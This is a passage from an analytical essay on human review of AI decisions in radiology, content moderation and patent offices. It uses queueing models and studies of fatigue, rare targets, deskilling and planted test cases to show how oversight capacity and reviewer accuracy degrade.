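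We cannot tell learning from deference by looking at the rejection rate. Suppose, for example, that 85 of every 100 alerts are for real clots and 15 are false alarms.

| | First year | Second year, if they learn | Second year, if they defer |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms rejected | 14 | 11 | 5 |
| Genuine clots rejected | 16 | 1 | 7 |
| All alerts rejected | 30 | 12 | 12 |
| Wrong decisions | 17 | 5 | 17 |

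Radiologists reject 12% of alerts in both versions of the second year. They make far fewer mistakes if they have learned, but just as many as before if they have deferred, and most of those mistakes are now false alarms that they accept. A hospital could not tell which had happened from its override rate, and neither could a court that used the rate as evidence of human oversight.

The study's other figures are also inconclusive. The number of scans the average radiologist read each month nearly doubled, from 5.3 to 10.4, while the time from ordering a scan to diagnosis stayed at about 3.6 or 3.7 hours. But the monthly count includes only scans for suspected clots, a small part of most radiologists' work, and changes in staffing could explain the increase.

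The researchers also report no change in mortality, but the share of patients who died within 30 days rose from 4.34% to 5.13%, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. The share who died within a year barely changed, from 11.71% to 11.84%. Emergency departments ordered 75% of the scans after the AI arrived, up from 56%, and the later period included the covid-19 pandemic, so the patients may have been sicker. The figures are poor evidence that radiologists could read more scans and defer more often without harming patients, though they don't show that the AI harmed anyone either.

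Follow-up scans are a more direct way to check disagreements. Among patients who had another scan within 30 days after a radiologist rejected an alert, the radiologist and the AI both found a clot on that scan 31% of the time and both found none 65% of the time. Most of the rejections may therefore have been right. However, judging by the percentages, there were only about 26 such patients. Doctors are also more likely to order another scan for someone who is still ill, and clots can form or dissolve between scans.

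A hospital could ask a panel of radiologists to read a random sample of flagged scans from each year, without the AI's output, to help tell whether the original radiologists had learned or deferred. If they had learned, they would reject fewer genuine clots over time but still reject most false alarms. If they had deferred, they would accept more genuine clots and more false alarms. The panel should also read some scans that the AI had passed as normal, because radiologists disagreed with only 2% to 3% of those throughout the study, and a missed clot is more dangerous than a false alarm.

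Recording each radiologist's opinion before the alert appears would also help. The hospital could then count how often the AI led a radiologist to change a right answer to a wrong one, as the study of lung pathologists did. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues plan to estimate the AI's effect on radiologists' skill using the staggered introduction of the software and the nearly random assignment of patients to radiologists.

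## Review capacity: what happens when cases outnumber reviewers' hours

Asking radiologists for an opinion before they see the AI's alert takes time, as does having a panel reread a sample of scans. Reviewers' hours are limited, and cases can arrive faster than reviewers can handle them, even if every reviewer is skilled and alert.

### Cases, minutes and hours

Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, puts the limit in one line. Let *V* be the number of cases that need review in a period, *L* the reviewer time each case takes at the required depth, and *C* the reviewer time available, or review capacity. People can review everything properly only if

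*V* × *L* ≤ *C*.

Suppose 100 moderators each spend six hours a day on reviews, for a total of 600 hours. If 24,000 posts arrive each day and a careful decision takes two minutes, reviewing them all would take 800 hours. The moderators can carefully review only 18,000 posts, or three-quarters of them.

The service can respond in four ways, or mix them:

| Response | What happens each day | What outsiders see |
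|---|---|---|
| Leave cases unreviewed | The software's decision stands on 6,000 posts | Quick decisions, no backlog, a larger automated share if the service reports one |
| Review faster | Moderators spend 90 seconds on each post | Quick decisions, no backlog, a person on every case |
| Let a backlog grow | 6,000 more posts join the queue | Longer and longer waits |
| Hire | 34 more moderators share the work | More staff, higher costs |

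A service that has too many cases and doesn't add staff can let a backlog grow, rush its reviewers, or quietly stop sending them cases. Only the backlog is obvious to users. A growing backlog is therefore a useful sign that oversight is failing, but the lack of one is weak evidence that the service has enough reviewers, because the other two responses can also prevent a backlog.

Faster review is especially hard to detect from the service's own records. Suppose the model gets 5% of posts wrong. With 18,000 posts and two minutes for each, moderators catch 80% of the 900 mistakes, which is 720. If the number of posts rises to 24,000 and moderators spend 90 seconds on each, they catch 60% of the 1,200 mistakes. The number of corrections is still 720, but missed mistakes rise from 180 to 480.

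These catch rates are invented, but patent offices provide some real evidence. Naito cites research on patent examiners, who get fewer hours for each application when they are promoted. After a promotion, examiners searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid.

An outsider can estimate the average time per decision by dividing the hours reviewers worked by the number of decisions they made. If a platform reports 24,000 human decisions from 600 hours of review, the average is 90 seconds. That rules out a claim that each decision got two minutes, though it doesn't show whether the decisions were good.

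Hiring solves the problem only if it keeps up with the growth in cases. Naito calculates that if the workload grows by 30% a year, doubling review capacity once delays the shortage by 2.6 years. Even a permanent 95% cut in the workload delays it by only 11.4 years. If capacity also grows by a steady percentage each year, the workload overtakes it only by growing at a higher rate.

Sudden surges are even harder to staff for. The Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as in November, and the trade press linked the surge to drafting with AI. An office can't train enough extra examiners in a month to handle such an increase.

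A service can also limit how many cases arrive. In 2026 the preprint server arXiv began limiting each person to two submissions a month. Naito proposes that patent offices, courts and journals cap the total review work they accept and make bulky submissions beyond the cap wait longer. In simulations, this delayed overload by a median of three years compared with strengthening review alone. But the simulations used assumed growth rates, and the advantage mostly disappeared if the effect wore off within about six years. A cap also moves the delay to the people whose submissions have to wait, which would be hard to justify for someone appealing against a disabled account.

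### Why waits rise before the hours run out

Waits become long well before reviewers run out of time. Utilisation is arriving work divided by the work reviewers can complete in the same period. In the simplest queue, the mean wait before a review starts is

average review time × utilisation / (1 − utilisation).

Mastrianni, Deshpande and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices*, use a formula of this form for scans. For one reviewer who clears 60 cases an hour on average, it gives:

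| Cases arriving per hour | Utilisation | Mean wait | Spare capacity per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 80% | 4 minutes | 12 cases |
| 57 | 95% | 19 minutes | 3 cases |
| 59.4 | 99% | 99 minutes | 0.6 cases |

Going from 57 cases an hour to 59.4 adds about 4% to the work and makes the wait five times as long.

Queues form even when a reviewer has enough hours on average, because idle minutes can't be saved for later. If cases came at even intervals and each took exactly a minute, none would wait, even at 59.4 an hour. Real cases come in bursts, and some take much longer than others. After a burst, the reviewer can clear the queue only in the time left over from new cases. If 30 cases are waiting, that takes about two and a half hours at 80% utilisation, 10 hours at 95% and 50 hours at 99%, and more bursts will probably arrive in the meantime.

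The formula assumes that cases arrive independently at a steady average rate, and that one reviewer takes them in order. It also assumes that review times follow an exponential distribution, with many short reviews and a few long ones, and that every case stays in the queue until it is reviewed. The waits are long-run averages, and at 99% utilisation a new queue would need weeks of continuous work to settle near its average. At 100% or more, the backlog keeps growing.

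Larger teams can safely be busier. If ten of these reviewers shared one queue at 95% utilisation, the mean wait would be under two minutes instead of 19, because a long case would hold up only one of them. A service loses much of this benefit if it splits its staff into small queues. On a platform with thousands of moderators, posts in Swahili might still wait a long time if only one moderator on duty reads the language. Waits in moderation are also longer than the formula suggests, because it assumes that cases arrive independently, and one news event can set off thousands of similar posts.

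Some backlog is normal. At 57 cases an hour and a 19-minute wait, about 18 cases are waiting on average. A growing backlog is more worrying. If the queue is longer every Monday morning than it was the Monday before, the service is probably taking in more work than its reviewers can do. The age of the oldest case is also worth checking, because a service that always takes the most urgent cases first can have a short average wait while some cases wait for months.

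### Choosing cases when the queue is long

A service that can't review every case has to choose which ones to review. Learning to defer is a field of research on training models to pass a case to a person when the person is more likely to be right. Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024) point out that this research had neglected limits on how much work people can do. Some researchers now account for the queue of waiting cases. *Learning When to Automate* (Montanari, Scarsini and Perchet, 2026) does this for customer service, where a chatbot tries each task first and a human agent takes over if necessary, and *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) does it for social media.

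In Lykouris and Weng's model, the software makes three linked choices:

1. **Classify**: when a post arrives, the software keeps it up or takes it down straight away.
2. **Admit**: the software decides whether to add the post to the queue for human review.
3. **Schedule**: when a reviewer is free, the software picks which waiting post comes next.

The software decides whether to remove a post based only on its type, such as whether it contains a certain word. A reviewer determines whether the post itself is harmful and reverses the software's decision if it was wrong. Until that review, a harmful post that the software left up keeps doing damage, and a harmless post that it removed stays hidden.

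Platforms usually use fixed thresholds to send posts to human reviewers, who get every post whose estimated harm falls in a middle band. Lykouris and Weng identify two problems with this. First, the average harm of a type of post doesn't show how much posts of that type vary. A type may look harmless on average but include a few terrible posts, and a reviewer would be more useful there than on a borderline type whose posts are all much alike. Second, fixed thresholds don't adjust to the length of the queue, so reviewers get more posts than they can handle on busy days and sit idle on quiet ones while the software makes mistakes outside the middle band.

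Their algorithm, BACID, weighs the harm that a review could prevent against the queue it would join. It admits a post if

*β* × *r* × *ℓ* ≥ *Q*.

Here *r* is the expected harm per period from leaving the decision to the software, *ℓ* is the number of periods for which people will view the post, and *Q* is the number of posts of the same type already waiting. The weight *β* sets how much queueing the platform will accept to prevent a given amount of harm. Suppose *r* is 0.2, *ℓ* is 500 and *β* is 0.1. The left side is then 10, so the post joins the queue if 10 or fewer posts of the same type are waiting. If *r* were 0.4, the post would join a queue of up to 20. When a reviewer becomes free, BACID picks the type with the longest queue, after adjusting for how quickly people can review each type.

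Lykouris and Weng tested this in a simulation with 500,000 periods and two types of post, one usually harmless and one borderline. The simulation repeatedly cycled between nine reviewers for 4,000 periods and two reviewers for 1,000. Borderline posts arrived at 0.4 per period. Nine reviewers could handle 0.45 posts per period, but two could handle only 0.1.

A fixed rule that sends every borderline post to reviewers creates a growing backlog when the number of reviewers alternates between nine and two. Each time it falls to two, 300 posts pile up, and the nine reviewers then clear only about 200 of them before it falls again, leaving about 100 more posts waiting after each cycle. In the main test, people viewed each post for only 500 periods, so reviewers would soon be judging posts that nobody was looking at any more.

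The researchers measured regret, which is the extra harm compared with an ideal system that has the same reviewers but no waiting. BACID's average regret stayed close to zero. Five simpler rules did much worse, including one that adjusted to the current numbers of posts and reviewers but not to the number of posts waiting.

BACID's regret has a proven upper limit. If people view posts for 100 times as long, that limit rises only tenfold, while the regret from using only software, or from sending everything to human reviewers, can rise a hundredfold. No rule that chooses without randomness can guarantee slower growth than BACID's.

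These results assume that the software already has accurate estimates of how harmful each type of post tends to be. In practice it has to learn this from reviewers' decisions. A long queue delays those decisions, so the software keeps making the same mistakes until they arrive. It also learns nothing from posts it never sends to reviewers.

In a second simulation, half of the posts of one type were harmful, and people viewed them for a long time. Posts of the other type were harmful 95% of the time, but people viewed them for a tenth as long. A common learning method, which gives extra priority to types it has little data on, still never sent reviewers any posts of the second type, because the queue for the first was always longer. The software therefore never learned that it should remove nearly all posts of the second type. A modified version of BACID avoids this by letting one post at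 a time skip the queue if the software needs to learn from it. The extra regret from having to learn shrinks the longer the system runs.

The model assumes that reviewers are always right, which the experiments on joint decisions contradict, and its tests used simulated posts. It is still a good account of what a well-run service would do when overloaded. Such a service would leave more decisions to software when cases surge, so a yearly average of the share of decisions made by people could hide days when people reviewed very little.

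### Who waits longer when AI reorders the scans

Triage software moves suspicious scans up the list but doesn't give radiologists more time, so shortening the wait for some patients means others must wait longer. Researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which has cleared more than 87 of these devices, have calculated how much longer those other patients wait.

Thompson, Levine and colleagues (2024), in *Applying queueing theory to evaluate wait-time-savings of triage algorithms*, modelled a radiologist who takes 10 minutes per scan on average and is busy 80% of the time. One patient in ten has the urgent disease. The AI has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 89%, about the average for cleared devices, and the radiologist drops any other scan as soon as it flags one. The AI saves patients with the disease about 36 minutes on average. The same assumptions give the waits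 for everyone else:

| Patients | Mean wait without AI | Mean wait with AI |
|---|---|---|
| All with the disease | 40 minutes | 4 minutes |
| With the disease, but missed by the AI | 40 minutes | 49 minutes |
| Without the disease | 40 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Everyone | 40 minutes | 40 minutes |

This is a good trade overall, because most of the delay falls on people who are not urgently ill. But the 5% of urgent patients whom the AI misses wait longer than they would without it. In a quiet clinic, where the radiologist is busy only 30% of the time, the AI saves just a few minutes because there is hardly any queue.

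False alarms reduce the time saved. Even with a specificity of 89%, about half of the flagged scans come from patients without the disease. If the AI flagged half of all patients without the disease instead of 11%, the saving would fall from 36 minutes to about 29, and the urgent patients it missed would wait about 79 minutes. If it flagged everyone, nobody's wait would be shorter. *Design and Scheduling of an AI-based Queueing System* (2024) begins with the same problem in content moderation, where a wrong prediction about one case also delays others.

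Some of the patients who wait longer may be urgent too. Mastrianni and colleagues modelled how long brain scans wait to be read when a device flags blocked arteries but not subdural haemorrhages, which are bleeds between the brain and the skull. At the threshold that saved the most time for patients with a blocked artery, those with a bleed waited up to about 15 minutes longer on average. With more false alarms, the saving shrank and the delay rose to about 50 minutes. Both effects were about a fifth smaller if the radiologist finished the current scan before turning to a flagged one. Hospitals can add a device for bleeds, but then scans showing an urgent condition that still has no device go to the back of the queue.

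The AI's mistakes may also take longer to review. Cai and Zychlinski (2025), in *When AI Is Not Enough*, modelled radiologists who work from two queues, one for scans the AI suspects and one for those it doesn't. Radiologists in the model need extra time to overturn a wrong answer, partly because they have to look again and document the correct diagnosis. The best order for the queues depends on how harmful delays are, how fast radiologists can read each kind of scan, how soon patients give up waiting and how much correcting the AI helps. If each mistake takes enough extra time, the best order can change, and in extreme cases the hospital may do better without AI triage.

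This extra time is an assumption of the model, but it is plausible, since radiologists in the PRAIM study spent much longer on scans where the AI's alert contradicted them. (Those scans were probably harder anyway.)

In a busy department, a little extra time per scan can make waits much longer. Suppose a radiologist who takes 10 minutes per scan is busy 90% of the time, so the mean wait is 90 minutes. If a tenth of the scans start taking twice as long, the radiologist will be busy 99% of the time, and the mean wait would eventually exceed 18 hours.

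### Turnaround times in one hospital

Hospital measurements support the queueing theory. Thompson, Fergus and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of AI-Triage on Radiologist Report Turnaround Time*, studied 11,252 chest scans for suspected blood clots in the lungs at one American academic medical centre, before and after it introduced triage software. They measured the average time from scan to first report for patients who had a clot.

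| | Before AI | After AI | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working hours | 68.9 minutes | 46.7 minutes | 22.2 minutes |
| Nights, weekends and holidays | 44.8 minutes | 42.0 minutes | 2.8 minutes |

The saving during working hours is unlikely to be due to chance, although its 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 6 to 39 minutes. The saving outside working hours could easily be zero.

The difference is probably due to how busy the radiologists were. A new scan of any type arrived every 2.17 minutes on average in working hours and every 3.19 minutes at other times. If three radiologists were reading and each took about 6 minutes per scan, they were busy roughly 94% of the time in working hours and 64% otherwise. A queueing model based on these figures predicted savings of 29.6 minutes in working hours and 2.1 minutes at other times, close to what the hospital saw.

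By the same model, a fourth radiologist during working hours would have cut the AI's time saving to nearly zero. The AI would be just as accurate, but there would be almost no queue to reorder. A large time saving from triage can therefore indicate that a department is short of radiologists. Differences in staffing may also explain why earlier studies disagree. Of three studies on suspected lung clots that Thompson and colleagues cite, one found a clear saving of 12 minutes, while the other two found savings of 7 and 8 minutes that could have been due to chance.

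The hospital study has weaknesses. The period after the software arrived included the covid-19 pandemic, which may have changed the patients and the staffing. The researchers also dropped about a third of the original scans because the recorded times were impossible, with reports finished before the scans. The records didn't show how many radiologists were working at any moment, so the researchers assumed there were three, based on what the department said was typical.

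### Whether better models shrink the queue

The strongest objection to this argument is that models keep improving. A better model produces uncertain results less often, so it can send people fewer cases even as total volume grows. The objection holds if the number of uncertain cases grows more slowly than reviewer hours and each case takes no longer to review than before.

Suppose a platform gets a million posts a day and sends human reviewers the 2% that its model classifies with low confidence. At two minutes each, those 20,000 posts take about 667 hours to review. The model then improves, and the low-confidence share falls to 1%.

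| Posts per day | Sent to people | Minutes per review | Reviewer hours needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 10,000 | 2 | 333 |
| 2 million | 20,000 | 2 | 667 |
| 3 million | 30,000 | 2 | 1,000 |
| 2 million | 20,000 | 3 | 1,000 |

The last row is a real possibility, because a better model takes over the easy cases first and leaves people with the hard ones.

Better AI can also increase the number of cases. Naito cites a study of more than two million preprints, in which researchers who adopted language models produced 24% to 89% more papers, depending on their field and background. Somebody still has to review the extra papers, however polished they are. If the number of cases triples while the error rate halves, the total number of errors rises by half.

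The objection is strongest where the service controls how many cases it takes on. A breast-screening programme decides whom to invite and how often, so software that halves the readings frees up radiologists. Naito makes an exception for diagnosis by a fixed medical staff for this reason. The objection is weaker for social media, patents and journals, where anyone can submit and AI makes submitting easier.

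A platform can shorten its review queue by letting software decide more cases alone, as Meta has done while cutting its review staff. A shorter queue therefore doesn't show that the model has improved. Random audits of the software's decisions, before and after the change, would show whether more mistakes now never reach reviewers.

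## Attention: how individual reviewers change with workload and rare errors

The queueing formulas treat a reviewer's two-hundredth decision of the day as no worse than the first. When it is worse, there are at least four possible causes, all of which people tend to call fatigue. Reviewers may lose concentration during a long watch (the vigilance decrement) or miss more targets because targets are rare (the low-prevalence effect). They may also hurry to meet a quota, or lose skill because the model has been doing most of the work. A break could restore their concentration, but it won't make targets more common or bring back a lost skill.

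### Long watches

During the Second World War, British radar operators detected fewer aircraft and submarines after 30 to 45 minutes on duty. The psychologist Norman Mackworth reproduced the problem with a clock whose hand moved in small jumps, about one a second. Roughly 12 times in half an hour, it jumped twice as far. Air force observers watched it for two hours and reported the double jumps. Their performance dropped after 30 minutes, and Mackworth recommended limiting such watches to that length. Later rules for other jobs set breaks for the same reason, every 20 to 30 minutes for European baggage screeners and every 10 to 15 minutes for people who examine cervical samples.

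The largest real-world test found no such drop. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, studied 360 readers in the English screening programme who examined mammograms from about 1.07 million women. They counted how many women's scans each reader had examined since their last break of at least 20 minutes. Between the start of a session and the 200th woman, the average reading time fell from 74 seconds to 55, and the recall rate fell from 4.66% to 3.24%. The share of cancers found did not change significantly.

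That result does not rule out some loss in cancer detection. Every five extra scans multiplied the odds of finding a cancer by 0.998, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.994 to 1.0008. Over 200 scans, this compounds to about 8% lower odds, with a range from 21% lower to 3% higher. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues discuss a Norwegian study of 148 radiologists that did find a small drop. Over the first 100 scans, cancers found fell by 5% and false alarms by 19%. In both countries, readers seem to have become more reluctant to recall women as a session went on, which is different from paying less attention.

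Mackworth's observers had only a moment to notice a double jump, while a mammogram stays on the screen until the radiologist moves on. Radiologists also choose when to rest. A moderator watching live video is probably in a situation closer to that of Mackworth's observers than one working through a queue of posts.

Results from online tasks are mixed. *A Glimpse Far into the Future* (2016) found that crowd workers, who are paid to do small tasks online, maintained the same quality throughout their time on a task. In *Social Turing Tests* (2012), people judged whether social media profiles were fake. Experts sped up without becoming less accurate, but crowd workers' accuracy tended to fall. Crowd workers can stop whenever they like, but moderators on a shift usually can't.

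### Long shifts and heavy days

A whole shift is much longer than two hours of mammograms. *Effect of shift schedule and volume on interpretive accuracy* examined 2.9 million scans handled by a remote-reading company and found 4,294 major errors. Half of them came at least 10 hours into a shift, with a peak between 10 and 12 hours. *Errors in Radiology* cites research in which 29% of trainees' errors fell in the last two hours of 12-hour night shifts, compared with the 17% expected if errors were spread evenly. Both results also depend on how many scans people read per hour.

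In the company's data, shifts with a major error averaged 119 scans, compared with 68 for all shifts. This difference is not evidence that radiologists read worse on busy days, because a shift with twice as many scans has twice as many chances for an error. Shift sizes varied so much (their standard deviation was 60) that shifts with an error would average about 121 scans even if every scan carried the same risk.

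The number of errors per scan is a fairer measure. In *Shift Volume Directly Impacts Neuroradiology Error Rate*, Ivanovic, Broadhead and colleagues (2024) calculated it for specialists in brain and spine scans at an American hospital, using 643 errors from 2014 to 2020.

| Scans read in the shift | Errors found per 1,000 scans |
|---|---|
| 24 or fewer | 1.59 |
| 25 to 66 | 2.44 |
| 67 to 90 | 3.03 |
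| 91 or more | 2.07 |

Few shifts had 91 scans or more, so the lower rate in the last row may be due to chance. The rate for shifts of 19 scans or fewer was 1.34, less than half the rate for shifts of 67 to 90. The higher rate is 2.26 times the lower one, or 126% higher, not "226% higher" as printed in the paper. The study also has serious weaknesses. The researchers chose the workload cutoffs that separated the groups most clearly, they did not adjust for how difficult the scans were, and their checks caught only a fraction of all errors.

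Studies at other hospitals have found no such pattern, or the opposite. In *Workload as a predictor of radiographer preliminary image evaluation accuracy*, workload rose by almost half from one shift to the next, but accuracy did not change significantly. In *Reflections on training and management of junior radiologists*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) studied 8,338 emergency reports at a hospital in Shanghai where senior radiologists check everything that junior ones write. The seniors corrected 28.9% of reports from the first part of the day shift and 22.2% from the rest. At night, the rate fell from 22.9% to 19.0%.

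The correction rate may have fallen because the junior radiologists in Shanghai improved as they settled in. They also had only a third as many reports per hour late at night, which could have reduced their errors. But the rate would also fall if tired senior radiologists overlooked mistakes. Override rates are hard to interpret for the same reason.

### Rare targets

In the best-known experiments on rare targets, Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search simulated baggage X-rays for a target and varied how often one was present. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did.

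Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people demanded much more evidence before reporting one, but they were no worse at telling targets from other things. The effect grew as targets became rarer, and professionals were no less prone to it than novices.

Suppose a reviewer looks at 1,000 images, 10 of which contain a target. In both rows, the reviewer is equally good at telling images with a target from those without, and only how much evidence they need to raise an alarm changes.

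| Evidence the reviewer demands | Targets missed | False alarms | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less | 1 | 99 | 100 |
| More | 3 | 21 | 24 |

Demanding more evidence before flagging a case is sensible for a reviewer who wants to be right as often as possible, but it becomes a problem when a miss is far worse than a false alarm, as in cancer screening. Telling reviewers to concentrate may not help much, because they are not necessarily being careless.

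Laboratory studies may exaggerate the effect. Caruso and colleagues found that it was larger when people learned after every image whether they had been right, since the feedback mostly confirmed that nothing was there. Radiologists and moderators rarely get such quick feedback. Smaller studies also reported larger effects, which could mean that weak results went unpublished. Few experiments used targets rarer than 1 in 100, so nobody can be sure how people behave when a model makes one mistake in a thousand.

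When clear examples of a category become rare, people who sort items without feedback sometimes start to count milder ones. Moderators who seldom see serious abuse might therefore begin removing posts they would once have left up, although the evidence comes from laboratory tasks, not moderation.

### When a better model leaves fewer mistakes

A person who checks a model's work is looking for its mistakes. Improving the model makes those mistakes rarer, so the reviewer may catch a smaller share of them. This example follows 10,000 cases through two versions of a model, using assumed rates for errors, catches and wrong reversals.

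| | Model wrong in 5% of cases | Model wrong in 0.5% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Model's mistakes | 500 | 50 |
| Share that reviewers catch | 80% | 50% |
| Mistakes caught | 400 | 25 |
| Mistakes left | 100 | 25 |
| Correct answers wrongly reversed (0.5%) | 48 | 50 |
| All errors after review | 148 | 75 |

The reviewers now catch a much smaller share of mistakes, but the number of uncaught mistakes has fallen by three-quarters. Even if the reviewers caught nothing, the better model would leave only 50 uncaught mistakes, half as many as before, so a falling catch rate is not a reason to keep a worse model.

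Small reductions in the error rate are riskier than large ones, because a drop in the catch rate can more easily outweigh them. If the error rate fell only from 5% to 4% and the catch rate fell from 80% to 70%, uncaught mistakes would rise from 100 to 120 per 10,000 cases. The remaining mistakes may also be subtle ones that even an alert reviewer would struggle to see.

More importantly, review adds errors in the second column. The better model makes 50 errors without reviewers, but there are 75 after they check its work, because they reverse more right answers than wrong ones. This could easily change, since people who demand more evidence before they object also raise fewer false alarms. If reviewers wrongly reversed only 0.1% of the model's correct answers, the total would be 35. With a 50% catch rate, review reduces errors as long as that share is below about 1 in 400. A service therefore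 needs to know both rates to decide whether review is worth doing.

### Quotas and hurried decisions

Reading faster seems to cause more misses, but the size of the effect is uncertain. *The ins and outs of errors in oncology imaging* cites an estimate that doubling a radiologist's reading rate raises the risk of overlooking something by 25%.

If that is right, an overloaded service may do better to review cases faster than to leave some unreviewed. Suppose 40 cancers are scattered among a day's scans, and radiologists miss 20% of cancers at their normal pace. If they have time to read only half of the scans at that pace, they would find 16 cancers. At double speed they could read every scan, and if their miss rate rose by a quarter, to 25%, they would find 30. Even if the estimated increase is 25 percentage points, which would raise the miss rate to 45%, they would still find 22. This example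 ignores false alarms and assumes that the unread scans are left out at random, whereas a good triage model could make a better selection.

Time per case is a poor guide to quality when reviewers choose it themselves. AuntMinnie's *Neuroradiology exam reading errors slow workflow, boost shift volume* reports another analysis by Ivanovic's team, in which errors were associated with longer reading times as well as busier shifts. This is probably because hard scans take longer and also cause more mistakes. Likewise, radiologists in the PRAIM study spent less time on scans tagged normal, but that alone doesn't show that they read those scans badly.

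There is little evidence on how workload affects moderators. *HateBuffer* (2025) tested software that tones down hateful comments to protect the people who review them. Average accuracy was between 75% and 80% in every group and did not differ significantly, although some groups took longer. But the experiment varied the wording of the comments and did not test the effect of a quota. The evidence that people do worse when a manager sets the pace comes mainly from patent examiners. It is reasonable to expect a similar effect among moderators, but any estimate of its size would be a guess.

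### Skill after working with AI

Reviewers can find what a model missed only if they could have found it without the model. The most direct evidence on whether AI weakens this skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths called polyps in the bowel. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before the centres introduced AI and the three months after. Sánchez reports that the 19 doctors, all experienced, found adenomas, polyps that can become cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after.

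The drop is unlikely to be due to chance, but AI may not have caused it. The patients may have differed between the two periods, and they were not randomly assigned to have AI. In the Science Media Centre's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, said there were several reasons not to blame AI alone.

A larger Norwegian trial found no lasting loss in polyp detection. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI, and recorded how often each doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

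| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After losing AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 with less experience | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 with more experience | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After adjustment for differences between patients, these doctors performed about as well afterwards as before, so they had neither lost skill nor learned anything lasting. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp afterwards were between 24% lower and 12% higher than before. That range is consistent with a modest loss, but not with one as large as the 31% drop in adjusted odds in Poland.

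The two studies may both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when the researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may disappear once doctors stop using AI. It would still be a problem for a hospital that plans to keep its AI and wants doctors to notice what it misses. Another possible explanation is that the experienced Norwegian doctors never relied on the AI much, since they found no more polyps with it than without it.

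Training with AI could even help. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), doctors who had learned with AI later did better than those who had learned without it. But the study included only six doctors, so a couple of talented trainees could account for the result.

Radiologists may face a different loss if AI reads the normal scans for them. *Radiologist burnout* argues that reading many normal scans lets radiologists recalibrate and keeps normal anatomy fresh in their minds. The doctors in these colonoscopy studies all kept seeing healthy patients, so the studies can't show whether losing normal cases matters.

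### Planted test cases

A service can hide cases with known answers among the real ones. Many countries require this in airports, where software adds weapons to images of passengers' bags and then notifies the screener that they were fake. Airports use the results mainly to train and monitor screeners, but planted cases might also make real targets easier to find.

In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had students search for letters on a screen. In one experiment, planting 50 known targets among 150 real searches raised the share of real targets found from 68.0% to 75.6%, with no significant change in false alarms. When students were looking for two letters and the researchers planted only one, the students got no better at finding the other. Eye tracking showed that students looked sooner at shapes resembling the planted letter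 but did not search more of the screen, which may explain why.

This is a serious limitation for people who check a model, because a service can plant only the kinds of mistake it already knows about, and the benefit may not extend to new kinds. The share of planted cases was also very high. A quarter of everything the students saw was planted, which for a radiologist would mean reading one planted cancer for every three real scans. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, planting cases did not lead to more targets being found than having two people look.

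Planted cases are probably more useful for measuring reviewers than for improving them. If reviewers catch 120 of 200 planted mistakes, their catch rate for mistakes like those is 60%, give or take 7 percentage points. Ordinary records can't be used to calculate this rate because they don't show how many real mistakes went unnoticed. Planted cases with correct answers would similarly measure how often reviewers wrongly reverse them.

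Most other attempts to reduce the low-prevalence effect have failed. Becker and colleagues list several failed attempts, including making people wait before they answer, filming them, and showing them which parts of the image they had not looked at. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe and colleagues tried seven methods, and only short bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, though these also increased false alarms.

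### Breaks, rotation and limits on volume

The case for compulsory breaks every half hour is weak when people set their own pace. In a study of airport screeners that Taylor-Phillips and colleagues describe, those who worked for up to 60 minutes and chose their own breaks found as many fake threats as those who stopped after 20. In the trial that supplied the English mammography data, the two readers went through each batch in opposite orders so that they would not both be tired when they read the same woman's mammogram. This made no difference to the number of cancers found. Frequent breaks may even do harm, because readers were more inclined to recall healthy women after them. Rotation makes more sense for live monitoring, where a person can't pause the work.

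Limiting shift length has better support, since errors seem to peak after about 10 hours. Limits on the number of scans are harder to set. Ivanovic and colleagues recommend 19 to 26 scans per shift. British guidelines allow up to six CT or MRI scans an hour and Japanese ones up to four, which would be 54 and 36 in a nine-hour shift.

A strict limit would also require three times as many shifts. At 80 scans per shift, 10,000 scans take 125 shifts and, by the American hospital's figures, produce about 30 detected errors. At 26 per shift, they take 385 shifts and produce about 16. The limit would prevent those 14 errors only if the lighter workload caused the lower error rate.

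### Deciding before seeing the model's answer

Reviewers can also record their own decision first and see the model's answer afterwards. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* describes a breast-screening study in which AI checked scans that two readers had already passed, and an arbitrator looked at any it flagged. The extra check found between 0.7 and 1.6 more cancers per 1,000 women. The study supports adding an AI check after the human decision, but it didn't compare this with showing readers the AI's answer from the start.

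This approach can't remove the low-prevalence effect, because the reviewer is still looking for something rare. It may protect skill better, since reviewers keep practising without help, although the colonoscopy studies did not test that. It also gives up most of the time the model could save. A hospital could save more of that time by hiding the model's answer until the radiologist has decided on only a random tenth of cases. If radiologists missed more on those cases from one year to the next, the hospital would have an early warning that their unaided skill was declining.

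## When human review counts as real review

Some services give reviewers little chance to change an outcome, even when they recognise the model's mistake. Review is nominal when a person signs off on decisions but has no real chance of changing them.

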